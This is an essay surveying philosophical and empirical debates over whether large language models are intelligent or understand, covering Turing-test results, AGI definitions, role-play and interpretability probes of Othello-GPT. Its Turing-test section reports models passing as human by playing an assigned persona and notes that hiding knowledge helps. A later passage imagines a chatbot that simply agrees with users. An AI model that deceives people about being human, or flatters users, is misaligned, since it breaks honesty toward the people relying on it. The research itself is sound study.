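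*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full account of an experiment whose main result became known in March 2025. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes messaging a person and an AI system side by side, then said which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56% of its games with the same instructions.

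The test's design rules out some easy explanations for a machine's success. In simpler versions, the interrogator talks to one witness at a time, so any machine can pass if the interrogator calls everyone human. Here interrogators had to choose between a machine and a person. A win rate near 50% could also mean that they were guessing, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. ELIZA won only 23% of its games, which shows that interrogators could detect a weak machine. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. GPT-4.5 won 69% of its games among the students and 76% among the Prolific workers. When the researchers later gave interrogators fifteen minutes, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and ELIZA 17%.

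It is much less clear that the test measures intelligence. GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games when Jones and Bergen told it to pass as human but gave it no persona. The model had the same knowledge when it passed with a persona, so most of the difference came from its manner. GPT-4o without a persona won 21%, no better than ELIZA, although it can do many things ELIZA can't. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something tended to be right, so a knowledgeable machine does better by hiding its knowledge.

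Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how well a witness fits people's expectations of humans and machines. They argue that the models did not win by tricks of style alone, because a winning model had to seem more human than an actual person. That is a fair point about imitation, but few interrogators asked the kind of question an oral examiner would. Jones and Bergen also leave open whether experts, or judges with practice and a reward for being right, would do better.

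### The argument from fairness

A broader argument appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, claimed that current LLMs already have artificial general intelligence (AGI). (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing test study.) From the account that Erika Johnson wrote for the university, one can reconstruct their argument roughly as follows:

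1. People credit one another with general intelligence on the evidence of breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They don't inspect each other's brains.
2. The other features that distinguish people from machines, such as having a body, are not necessary for general intelligence.
3. The same evidence should therefore support the same conclusion about a machine.
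4. Current LLMs show breadth and depth comparable to those of individual people.
5. So current LLMs have general intelligence.

For the fourth step, Eddy Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They say that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that failing the third can't disqualify the models from being called intelligent because hardly any human would pass it.

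Much of their case is about what general intelligence doesn't require. They argue that it doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either. It also doesn't require a human-like architecture or greater than human ability, which would be superintelligence. They reject autonomy, speed and profitability as requirements too. They argue that LLMs can be intelligent despite making things up, since people have false memories and cognitive biases and are still intelligent. They say the same about lacking a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

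Hawking grew up with an able body and fell ill as a young man, so his example shows that someone can remain intelligent with very little movement, but not that intelligence could develop without any. The comparison with human error is more convincing, at least as a point about the word "intelligence". A hospital would still want to know how often a model makes things up and whether a doctor would notice its mistakes.

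The ladder of tiers also has a problem. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to this literature. The pattern is partly why a person's medal in mathematics helps us guess how well they would handle other problems. We can't assume that it holds for machines, and if it doesn't, their success in olympiads is weak evidence that they can do simpler tasks that most adults manage.

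Two replies object to the demand for equal treatment itself. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that LLMs are less mysterious than people because engineers built them and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. In his view, this principle is enough to explain what the models do without referring to intelligence, and only behaviour that it cannot fully explain would be evidence of AGI.

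Vannacci's test is too strict. Every physical system has some mechanism that produces its behaviour, so if neuroscientists ever worked out the whole mechanism of the brain, the test would give them a reason to stop calling people intelligent. Still, Vannacci is right that judging a machine differs from judging a person. Someone who judges a stranger to be intelligent already knows a good deal about humans, including what it is like to be one, but has to rely more on behaviour alone when judging a machine.

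Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that developers build LLMs to produce the signs by which people recognise thought, and that it is circular to use the same tests for building a system and for evaluating it. This is persuasive for conversation, because tuning on human ratings rewards answers that impress people, but less so for tasks where success doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Salvaggio grants that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes, since the program either runs or doesn't. His objection therefore weakens the evidence from the Turing-test tier more than the evidence from the expert tier.

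### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's 1981 lookup machine, mentioned above as the crudest picture of an LLM, was originally meant to challenge the idea that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation of up to an hour, with a reply for whatever an interrogator might type. At each turn the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It would do as well as a person in an hour-long Turing test, but it only matches strings, and the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

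No LLM can work like this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 100 tokens, about a paragraph, is

50,000^100 = 10^(100 × 4.699) ≈ 10^470

There are far more possible strings of 100 tokens than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but if just two tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 2^100 sensible strings, or about 10^30. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, which is less than 10^12. A model that replies sensibly across such a range has to compute its replies from something far more compact than a list of them. That could be a grasp of the subject or a great many shallow patterns, and the arithmetic is consistent with both.

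Nobody could build Block's machine either, but that doesn't save a purely behavioural definition of intelligence. If being intelligent simply means behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways, then Block's machine would be intelligent, even though it is too large for the universe. Most people think it would not be. Block concluded in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal processing that produces it, so two systems could be alike in everything they do or would do, and only one of them be intelligent. Elsewhere Block makes the similar point that the same movements might be a throw if they had one mental cause, and a dance to shake off ants if they had another.

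Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner processing. He compares it to a man who woos someone by repeating romantic lines that a friend whispers to him. The man isn't the author of what he says, but someone who heard only his words could not know this. Ben-Yami's idea of behaviour therefore seems to include where the words come from, which is close to what Block wanted to establish.

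The case made by Eddy Chen and his co-authors depends heavily on whether they treat performance as intelligence itself or as evidence of it. Block's machine is a counterexample to the first claim for anyone who shares the intuition, but it does little to weaken the second. Smoke is good evidence of fire even though we can imagine smoke without fire. Likewise, because the universe is too small to hold the table Block's machine would need, an hour of good conversation is good evidence that no such table produced it. In Johnson's account, they mostly treat performance as evidence, so they need to consider what besides intelligence could have produced it, including explanations more plausible than a complete table.

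### Unlike processes behind like outputs

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject the fourth step of the argument in their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, because they think benchmark results are poor evidence of general ability. Developers have a financial interest in high scores and sometimes train directly on benchmarks or on synthetic data that closely resemble them. A model trained this way can do well on the test but worse when conditions change slightly, as they say recent medical studies have found. Their example for the Turing test is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot reported to have passed by exploiting conversational cues and inexpert judges. The ELIZA control in the 2025 experiment partly addresses this worry, but small talk is still not a test of reasoning.

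They also cite an estimate that AI-driven automation would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that few firms report meaningful returns. These figures are hard to interpret as evidence about intelligence because they depend on both what the models can do and how quickly firms reorganise their work. They also cite analyses of individual tasks, but these date from 2023, before developers released reasoning models.

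Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Their example is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do the same with pictures they had never seen. They say this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the task the pigeons had learned. Likewise, an LLM that gives the same answers as a person may not share the person's capacity for judgement or for noticing errors.

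For a direct comparison, they rely on *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. In the first part of an experiment on judging the reliability of news outlets, the researchers gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets and asked them to label each one reliable or unreliable, with keywords explaining the verdict. The researchers then compared the verdicts with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against fixed standards.

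The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did less well with reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly labeled about a third of them unreliable. This error was more common for right-leaning outlets than for others. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate extreme rhetoric with misinformation and extended that association to legitimate conservative journalism.

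The models also did surprisingly well when given only an outlet's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Much of what looks like assessing a page may therefore be recalling the outlet's reputation.

In the second part, 50 Italian adults with no training in fact-checking followed the same procedure as software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each person and agent chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at a homepage and up to two articles, rated the outlet on the chosen criteria, and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The people judged 37 Italian-language outlets between them. Some sites blocked the agents, so the comparison covered 27 outlets.

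The people did little better than chance when measured against NewsGuard's ratings. The agents rejected every unreliable outlet, but they again rejected many reliable ones too. They rejected 77% of all the outlets that the people had accepted, regardless of NewsGuard's rating. People and agents both put factual accuracy first. After that the agents favoured transparency about ownership, a criterion that professional fact-checkers also use, while the people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

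Loru and colleagues interpret all this as "epistemia", their word for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. In retelling the experiment, Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that human evaluators often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when evidence was mixed, while the models issued confident verdicts. The main text of the original paper describes yes-or-no verdicts and five-point ratings of the criteria, but no measure of confidence or withheld judgement.

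The experiment also isn't a clear example of different processes producing similar outputs. The models' verdicts resembled those of NewsGuard's experts, but the experiment didn't examine how the experts reasoned. It did examine how the lay participants reached their verdicts, which differed sharply from the models'. If anything, the lay participants relied more on style, and the agents chose criteria more like a professional's. Evidence about the models' internal processing is also indirect, since it comes from the keywords and criteria they produced. The results from web addresses alone are the most telling, because judging by reputation doesn't help with an outlet that doesn't have one yet. But knowledgeable people also judge newspapers by reputation, and that doesn't make them unintelligent.

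Even without this experiment, we know that two systems can agree on every case anyone has tried and disagree on the next one. We have to test LLMs to learn whether they still perform well on such cases, in novel puzzles like those of ARC-AGI or in new mathematics, because we can't settle that by arguing about fairness.

### How the verdict changes with the definition

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse their opponents of weakening the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence that transfers to new situations, and that later writers lowered the standard, often when it suited companies. Eddy Chen and his co-authors say that commercial interests have instead set the standard too high, with industry leaders demanding perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody requires of an individual person. *Turing cycles*,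 a philosopher's blog post, adds that the switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" evokes superintelligence and science-fiction robots, even though the *Nature* article distinguishes general intelligence from superintelligence.

The older standard that Quattrociocchi and colleagues have in mind comes largely from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) wanted a definition that would cover humans, animals and machines. Informally, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

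Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning any computable situation that gives the agent observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so the maximum is 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The formula adds up these expected rewards over all environments, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program.

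The weights strongly affect how agents rank. For example, three environments with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits have weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that succeeds fully in the simplest and fails in the other two scores 0.125, while one with the opposite record scores 0.032. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification, and without it there is no obvious reason to prefer these weights to others that would rank agents differently.

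The formula doesn't give a yes-or-no answer about LLMs, because the scale has no point at which intelligence becomes general and nobody can calculate an LLM's exact score, since no procedure can compute K for every environment. An LLM connected to software that lets it act would presumably score above a chess program. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that robustness and generalisation are at the core of the definition, which is a reasonable reading of "a wide range of environments". But the definition is purely behavioural. Two agents that always act alike get the same score, whatever happens inside them, so Block's machine, with a large enough table, would score as well as the person it imitated. The definition therefore doesn't support the argument that outputs are not enough to show intelligence.

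*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues (2025), gives a testable definition of AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten domains using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of research on mental tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI.

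| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

By this definition, GPT-5 was a little over halfway to AGI. The same table helps explain why other people think such models are already AGI. In knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, which are close to the abilities that Eddy Chen and his co-authors emphasise, GPT-5 scores 36 of 40 points. In the other six domains it scores 21 of 60. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which abilities count and how many a system may lack, and the two groups could agree on every score. People also don't hold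 each other to a standard of 100 points. A deaf or blind adult would lose most of the points in one domain, and no one would doubt their general intelligence because of it.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its domains in advance, so that nobody can choose the ones a system is good at. It also notes that the definition measures coverage of domains, not transfer to new conditions. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that Hendrycks and colleagues reaffirmed generalisation as an essential criterion, although the reasoning domain does use novel problems. The definition also leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. This matters in practice, because GPT-4.5's results with and without a persona differed by 37 points.

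Giving each ability equal weight is also disputed. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing new memories. Equal weighting gives it nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions could be generally intelligent at all. The case of Henry Molaison suggests that this goes too far. After brain surgery, he could form almost no new memories of facts or events, yet he could converse and reason, and he did well on intelligence tests. His memory loss would still have made him unsuitable to take charge of a patient whose condition changed from week to week.

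A doctor with his condition might manage somewhat better with a notebook, and LLMs get something similar when a harness saves notes between sessions. Reynolds regards long inputs and external retrieval as ways to fake persistence. The model's score of zero for memory storage stands if it is judged alone, but judging it together with its notes would require running the memory tests again.

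## The case against a single yes or no

Whether an LLM can store memories depends on whether its saved notes count as part of it. Some researchers think the questions "Does it understand?" and "Is it intelligent?" also have no answer until someone specifies what they leave out. Others say an LLM is the wrong kind of thing to ask these questions about, because it is more like a library than a person, or because a chatbot is only a character. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs whenever treating it as having beliefs is a good way to predict what it does.

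### Naming the system, the subject and the sense

Pluralists hold that "understand" has several legitimate senses, and that a system may satisfy one but not another. A claim about understanding therefore has to name the system, the subject and the sense. Chen and colleagues designed their framework to fit this view, though they don't insist on it.

The verdict on even a small model can depend on how it is tested. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Harvard researcher Keyon Vafa describes training a model with colleagues on street directions in Manhattan and asking it for routes between various points. Its directions were accurate 99% of the time. But when the researchers turned the directions into a map, it contained invented roads, jumps across Central Park and diagonals through the city's right-angled grid.

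| System | Subject | Sense of "understand" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Getting from one place to another | Ability | Yes, on 99% of routes |
| The model alone | The layout of Manhattan | Ability | No, the map it implies is wrong |
| The model alone | Getting from one place to another | Internal model | No, it has no consistent map |
| The model plus software that checks each turn against a street map | Getting from one place to another | Internal model | Yes, if the map guides the routes |

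The last row is imaginary, but the other three verdicts all rest on the same experiment.

A system's history can also change the verdict. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. A second Alex is so similar that talking to them would have left the therapist in exactly the same state. Anyone who says the therapist understands the first Alex but not the second is judging by its history, since nothing inside it differs.

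A patient who asks whether a system understands her illness may reasonably feel that a table of verdicts evades the question. We can use one word for people because their different kinds of understanding usually go together. A taxi driver who can get anywhere in Manhattan almost certainly has a decent mental map of it, so we can infer how the driver will cope with a closed bridge. If we split the word into separate senses, we lose that inference, and a company can pick whichever sense its product satisfies.

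Chen and colleagues reply that the right sense of "intelligent" depends on the purpose. For a tool, performance may be all that matters, but someone who studies a chess program to learn about chess will care about what is inside it. For a companion or a therapist, history and experience plausibly matter more. This helps, but some products have more than one purpose. An AI psychiatrist that prescribes drugs is both a tool and a social partner, and its patients still need to know whether to take the pills. They can get that answer from pluralism only if someone specifies which sense in the table their safety depends on.

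### Libraries, markets and agents

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that the whole debate about intelligent agents is misconceived. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, give people access to what others have learned. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, also condense and reorganise information so that many people can coordinate. When the price of copper rises, a buyer can use less without knowing about a strike at a mine. The price is useful because it is so brief, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the mine.

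Farrell and colleagues think that an LLM condenses human writing in a similar way, losing much of the detail, and that users can then have the result rearranged. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues are more interested in how such a technology affects a society than in how an LLM's words get their meaning, which is what Lederman and Mahowald's bibliotechnism explains.

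Their co-author Cosma Shalizi tells a story to illustrate how similar an organisation and a computer can be. In January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program to prove theorems but were still waiting for a machine to run it on. Simon gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students, and gave each of them a card with one part of the program to carry out when called on. The group proved the theorems. One can describe everything they achieved without answering the question Searle would have asked, which is who in the room understood logic.

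Based on this view, Farrell and colleagues also predict that the models will be most accurate in situations common in the training data and least accurate in rare or new ones, because developers fit them to do well on average. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, add that a model may give no sign that it has reached a rare or new situation. A patient with an unusual disease could get a worse answer in the same confident tone.

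Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, also denies that general intelligence exists. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025, she says that mental capacities can conflict. She describes how her two-year-old son tried everything he could do with a spoon and an avocado, which taught him about spoons but got him little avocado. If exploring and getting things done conflict, no single scale can rank minds by both. The correlations behind *g* are a problem for her view, though she replies that IQ tests mostly measure how well people do at school.

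The economist Tyler Cowen, who was interviewing Gopnik, objected that reasoning models now prove theorems and make small discoveries. Gopnik answered that they reproduce patterns of reasoning found in text. She said she would be impressed if they designed experiments that revealed something nobody around them knew, and Cowen said they already did so in biology. Whoever was right, such an experiment could count against her view, so the view is partly a prediction about what LLMs will be able to do, and not just a proposal about how to describe them.

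The comparison with libraries fits less well when a model has tools that let it act. Shalizi makes the comparison most bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He says LLMs have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and lack even the kind of goals a thermostat has. He thinks worrying that they will become uncontrollable general intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about feral card catalogues.

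But a card catalogue does not act, whereas *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of LLMs that use tools, treats these systems as agents that make decisions and act. Lin points out that the loop a harness creates can work as a controller. A thermostat is also a controller, since it measures the temperature, switches the heating and measures again. A coding system that runs tests, reads the errors and keeps changing the program until the tests pass has a goal in at least that sense. Shalizi's denial may be true of the bare model but is hard to maintain for such a product.

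Critics of the word "agent" reply, according to *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025), that these systems have no goals apart from the prompts people give them. This distinguishes them from a cat, but much less from an employee on an assignment. A better reply starts from *Agents without Agency*, in which Timaite and Castelle contest the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. One could then say that the developers, the users and the software act together, much as the parts of a ministry do.

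This reply preserves the comparison with bureaucracies but weakens the one with libraries. A ministry, unlike a library, can refuse a visa or cut off a benefit, whether or not it has a mind. So the cultural-technology view doesn't rule out LLMs doing things nobody wanted, and Farrell and colleagues accept that some future AI systems could be full agents.

### A chatbot as a character

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) would let a chatbot talk about its beliefs and wishes, as long as everyone remembers that this is a performance. They distinguish the simulator from the characters it produces, which they call simulacra. The simulator is the base model together with the software that samples its tokens and a user interface. It can produce a kindly doctor or a villain, but on their view it has no beliefs or goals of its own. A character seems to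 have beliefs and goals to the extent that the performance is convincing. They also argue that there is no true self behind the character, because with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down".

Their example of twenty questions makes the difference clear. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and then answers questions about it. A chatbot can answer every question without having picked anything. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits its earlier answers, and if the player runs the last step again, it may name a different one. It only played the part of someone with an object in mind. (A reasoning model could write down an object in its hidden working at the start and stick to it.)

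Shanahan later remarked, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), that framing the behaviour as role play lets people use human terms for it with a degree of impunity. The framing also makes sense of a chatbot that describes its childhood, but it works less well for a chatbot's actions. An actor playing a surgeon doesn't operate on anyone, whereas a chatbot playing an assistant can send a real email. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a chatbot can affect the world, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

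Reasoning may be another exception. Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that a model that imitates thinking aloud, tests the steps it produces and revises them is reasoning, though without the grounding and common sense that make human reasoning more robust. They cite a proof that transformers can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write out intermediate steps than when they answer at once, so the steps help the model solve problems. Someone who imitates a person doing long division, and gets the right answer by writing down the right steps, has done long division. But a person can imitate a grieving widow without having lost a husband. The role-play view is therefore most convincing when a chatbot reports feelings or memories and least convincing when it solves a problem.

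### Belief as a way of predicting

Dennett argued that one can predict what something will do from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or from what it would be rational for it to do given its beliefs and desires. He called the third method the intentional stance. Someone playing a good chess program cannot win by calculating the voltages in its chips, and does better to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will see the threat to its queen. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict in this way is a believer, and there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs.

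This sounds too generous, since one could say that a lectern believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to stay there. Dennett answered that attributing beliefs to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict without them. He would credit a thermostat with very minimal beliefs, so he and Shalizi would disagree about an LLM even before examining one.

Applying the intentional stance to a chatbot gives mixed results. We can predict whether it will warn a patient on warfarin against taking ibuprofen far more easily by supposing that it knows the danger and wants to help than by working through billions of weights. But if a trivial change of wording reverses its advice, that supposition predicts badly, and we have less reason to say that the chatbot knows the danger.

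Critics object that a useful prediction doesn't show that a system has beliefs. Block's machine would be as predictable as a well-informed person, but it contains only a table. The same issue arises with LLMs. Yildirim and Paul proposed that LLMs have "instrumental knowledge", because their appropriate outputs are evidence that they have inferred the structure of a task. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, dispute this partly because it treats LLMs as agents rather than models. A computer model of the atmosphere can forecast a storm, but few people would say that it knows a storm is coming.

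Dennett's defenders can fairly ask what a belief would be beyond something we ascribe to predict behaviour, since people ascribe beliefs to one another without looking inside their heads. But two different ascriptions can predict the same behaviour for a long time. If a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user about a tax rule, it may have the rule right, or it may agree with whatever users say. The user will find out which only when the two ascriptions predict different behaviour, and may have filed the tax return by then.

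### Banning the word "intelligent"

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers recommends a way to find out how much of such a dispute is about words. The two sides stop using the key term and look for a disagreement that is part of the same dispute and that they can state without it. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal.

He borrows an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Once they describe the scene without the phrase "goes round", they have nothing left to argue about, because they all agree that the man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel and never gets behind its back.

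Much of the disagreement over AGI is also about what the term means, since people could agree on every one of GPT-5's scores and still disagree about which abilities AGI requires. A ban on the word "intelligent" has to cover "understand", "think" and "know" as well, or people will have the same argument about one of those words.

Some disagreements remain after the ban, and three of them can be tested by experiment. People can still disagree about what is inside a model, for example whether it contains one consistent map of Manhattan or many local rules. Much of the argument about belief is a disagreement of this kind, about whether some stable state in the network underlies what a chatbot tells people. People can also disagree about whether a model's success transfers to new problems. Farrell and colleagues predict that it will do worst on those, and researchers can test this prediction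 without applying any label to the model.

The third concerns whether human feedback selects for the outward signs of thought, as Salvaggio suspects, or for internal states that track the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think possible. Both could be right about different subjects, since a rater can easily tell whether a poem rhymes but may have no idea whether a diagnosis is correct. People would also still disagree after the ban about whether LLMs have experiences, but there is no accepted way to test this.

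The banned words still matter. A company that can call its product intelligent will find it easier to sell, and customers may trust the product more, even if the label doesn't settle any question of fact.

People also still disagree about when to rely on a system, and facts alone may not settle this practical question. For example, two doctors might accept that a system misses three tumours in every hundred. One might want to use it because the clinic has no radiologist, while the other might refuse because her radiologist misses only two.

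## What prediction training builds inside a model

Whether a model contains one map of Manhattan or many local rules is a question of fact. People who study neural networks have an advantage over people who study brains, because they can read and change every number in the system. The numbers aren't labeled, so researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they do.

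### Probes and interventions

Millière and Buckner explain the method with the earlier example, "The keys to the cabinet". If a model tracks the subject, it should represent "keys" as plural somewhere in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its prediction. Researchers can look for that representation there.

They first train a probe, which is a small separate classifier. It receives the activations from many sentences, along with the right answer for each (singular or plural), and then has to classify sentences it hasn't seen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

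score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. A positive score means "plural". In an invented case with only two activations, let w = (2, 1) and b = −0.5. Activations of (1.2, −0.4) then score 1.5, so the probe's answer is "plural", and activations of (−0.8, 0.6) score −1.5, so its answer is "singular".

If the probe does well, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it, just as a doctor's handwriting may reveal her age without her age affecting the prescription. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene by changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output. In the invented example, they could subtract the part of each list that lies along w, which leaves (0.4, −0.8) and (−0.4, 0.8). Both lists now score −0.5, so the probe can't tell plural from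 singular, although the lists still differ in other ways. If the model then gets its verbs wrong, it was relying on what the researchers removed. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model, and it became worse at making verbs agree.

When a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can also check whether the probe classifies the subject as plural. If it does, and changing the activations to represent a singular subject corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it had represented the subject as plural.

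Probes can mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, and found that they did worse than chance on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. Millière and Buckner suggest that such probes have learned to detect something like simple, positive sentences from Wikipedia, which tend to be true unless "not" is added.

### Othello without a board

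*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both steps to a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The list records where each disc was placed, but working out a disc's current colour requires tracking all the flips since.

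The network, Othello-GPT, had a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Its training didn't include the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to C5. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from human championships, of which they had about 140,000. In games not used for training, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

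"Emergent World Representations" describes a test for memorisation in which a network that predicts Othello moves was trained again without the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate in predicting legal moves was 0.02% on sequences it had never seen. The paper acknowledges that different openings can lead to the same position, so the network may have met some of the positions before.

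They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on the untrained network, so its accuracy came mostly from what Othello-GPT had learned, rather than from the probe computing the board from traces of the moves.

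The researchers changed the network's activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue with the same list of moves. They had to repeat the change at several layers in a row because later layers partly reversed it. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the change. In another 1,000 positions that legal play can never reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The second result is particularly hard to explain by memory, since no transcript could contain those positions.

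The failure of the linear probes left room for doubt. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues re-examined the version of the network trained on random games. They trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and these were almost always right (Beckmann and Queloz, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). The first linear probes had failed because "black" means "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To recover a disc's colour, a probe has to combine "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't do that. The network's description was arguably more convenient than the researchers', because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are "mine" and "yours".

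*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports that the models learned similar features of the board, and that matching those features to the board without labelled examples was up to 99% accurate.

Beckmann and Queloz point out that Othello-GPT holds the board in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to read, and that its moves change when researchers alter this internal board. This is their reply to the sceptical objection that a classifier could locate the jet streams in a climate simulation that has no variable for them, though nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. They also found that the probes' directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, so that together they form a rough picture of the board. They admit that this evidence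 is weaker, because they didn't test whether the network uses the arrangement, and a fainter version of it appears even with an untrained network.

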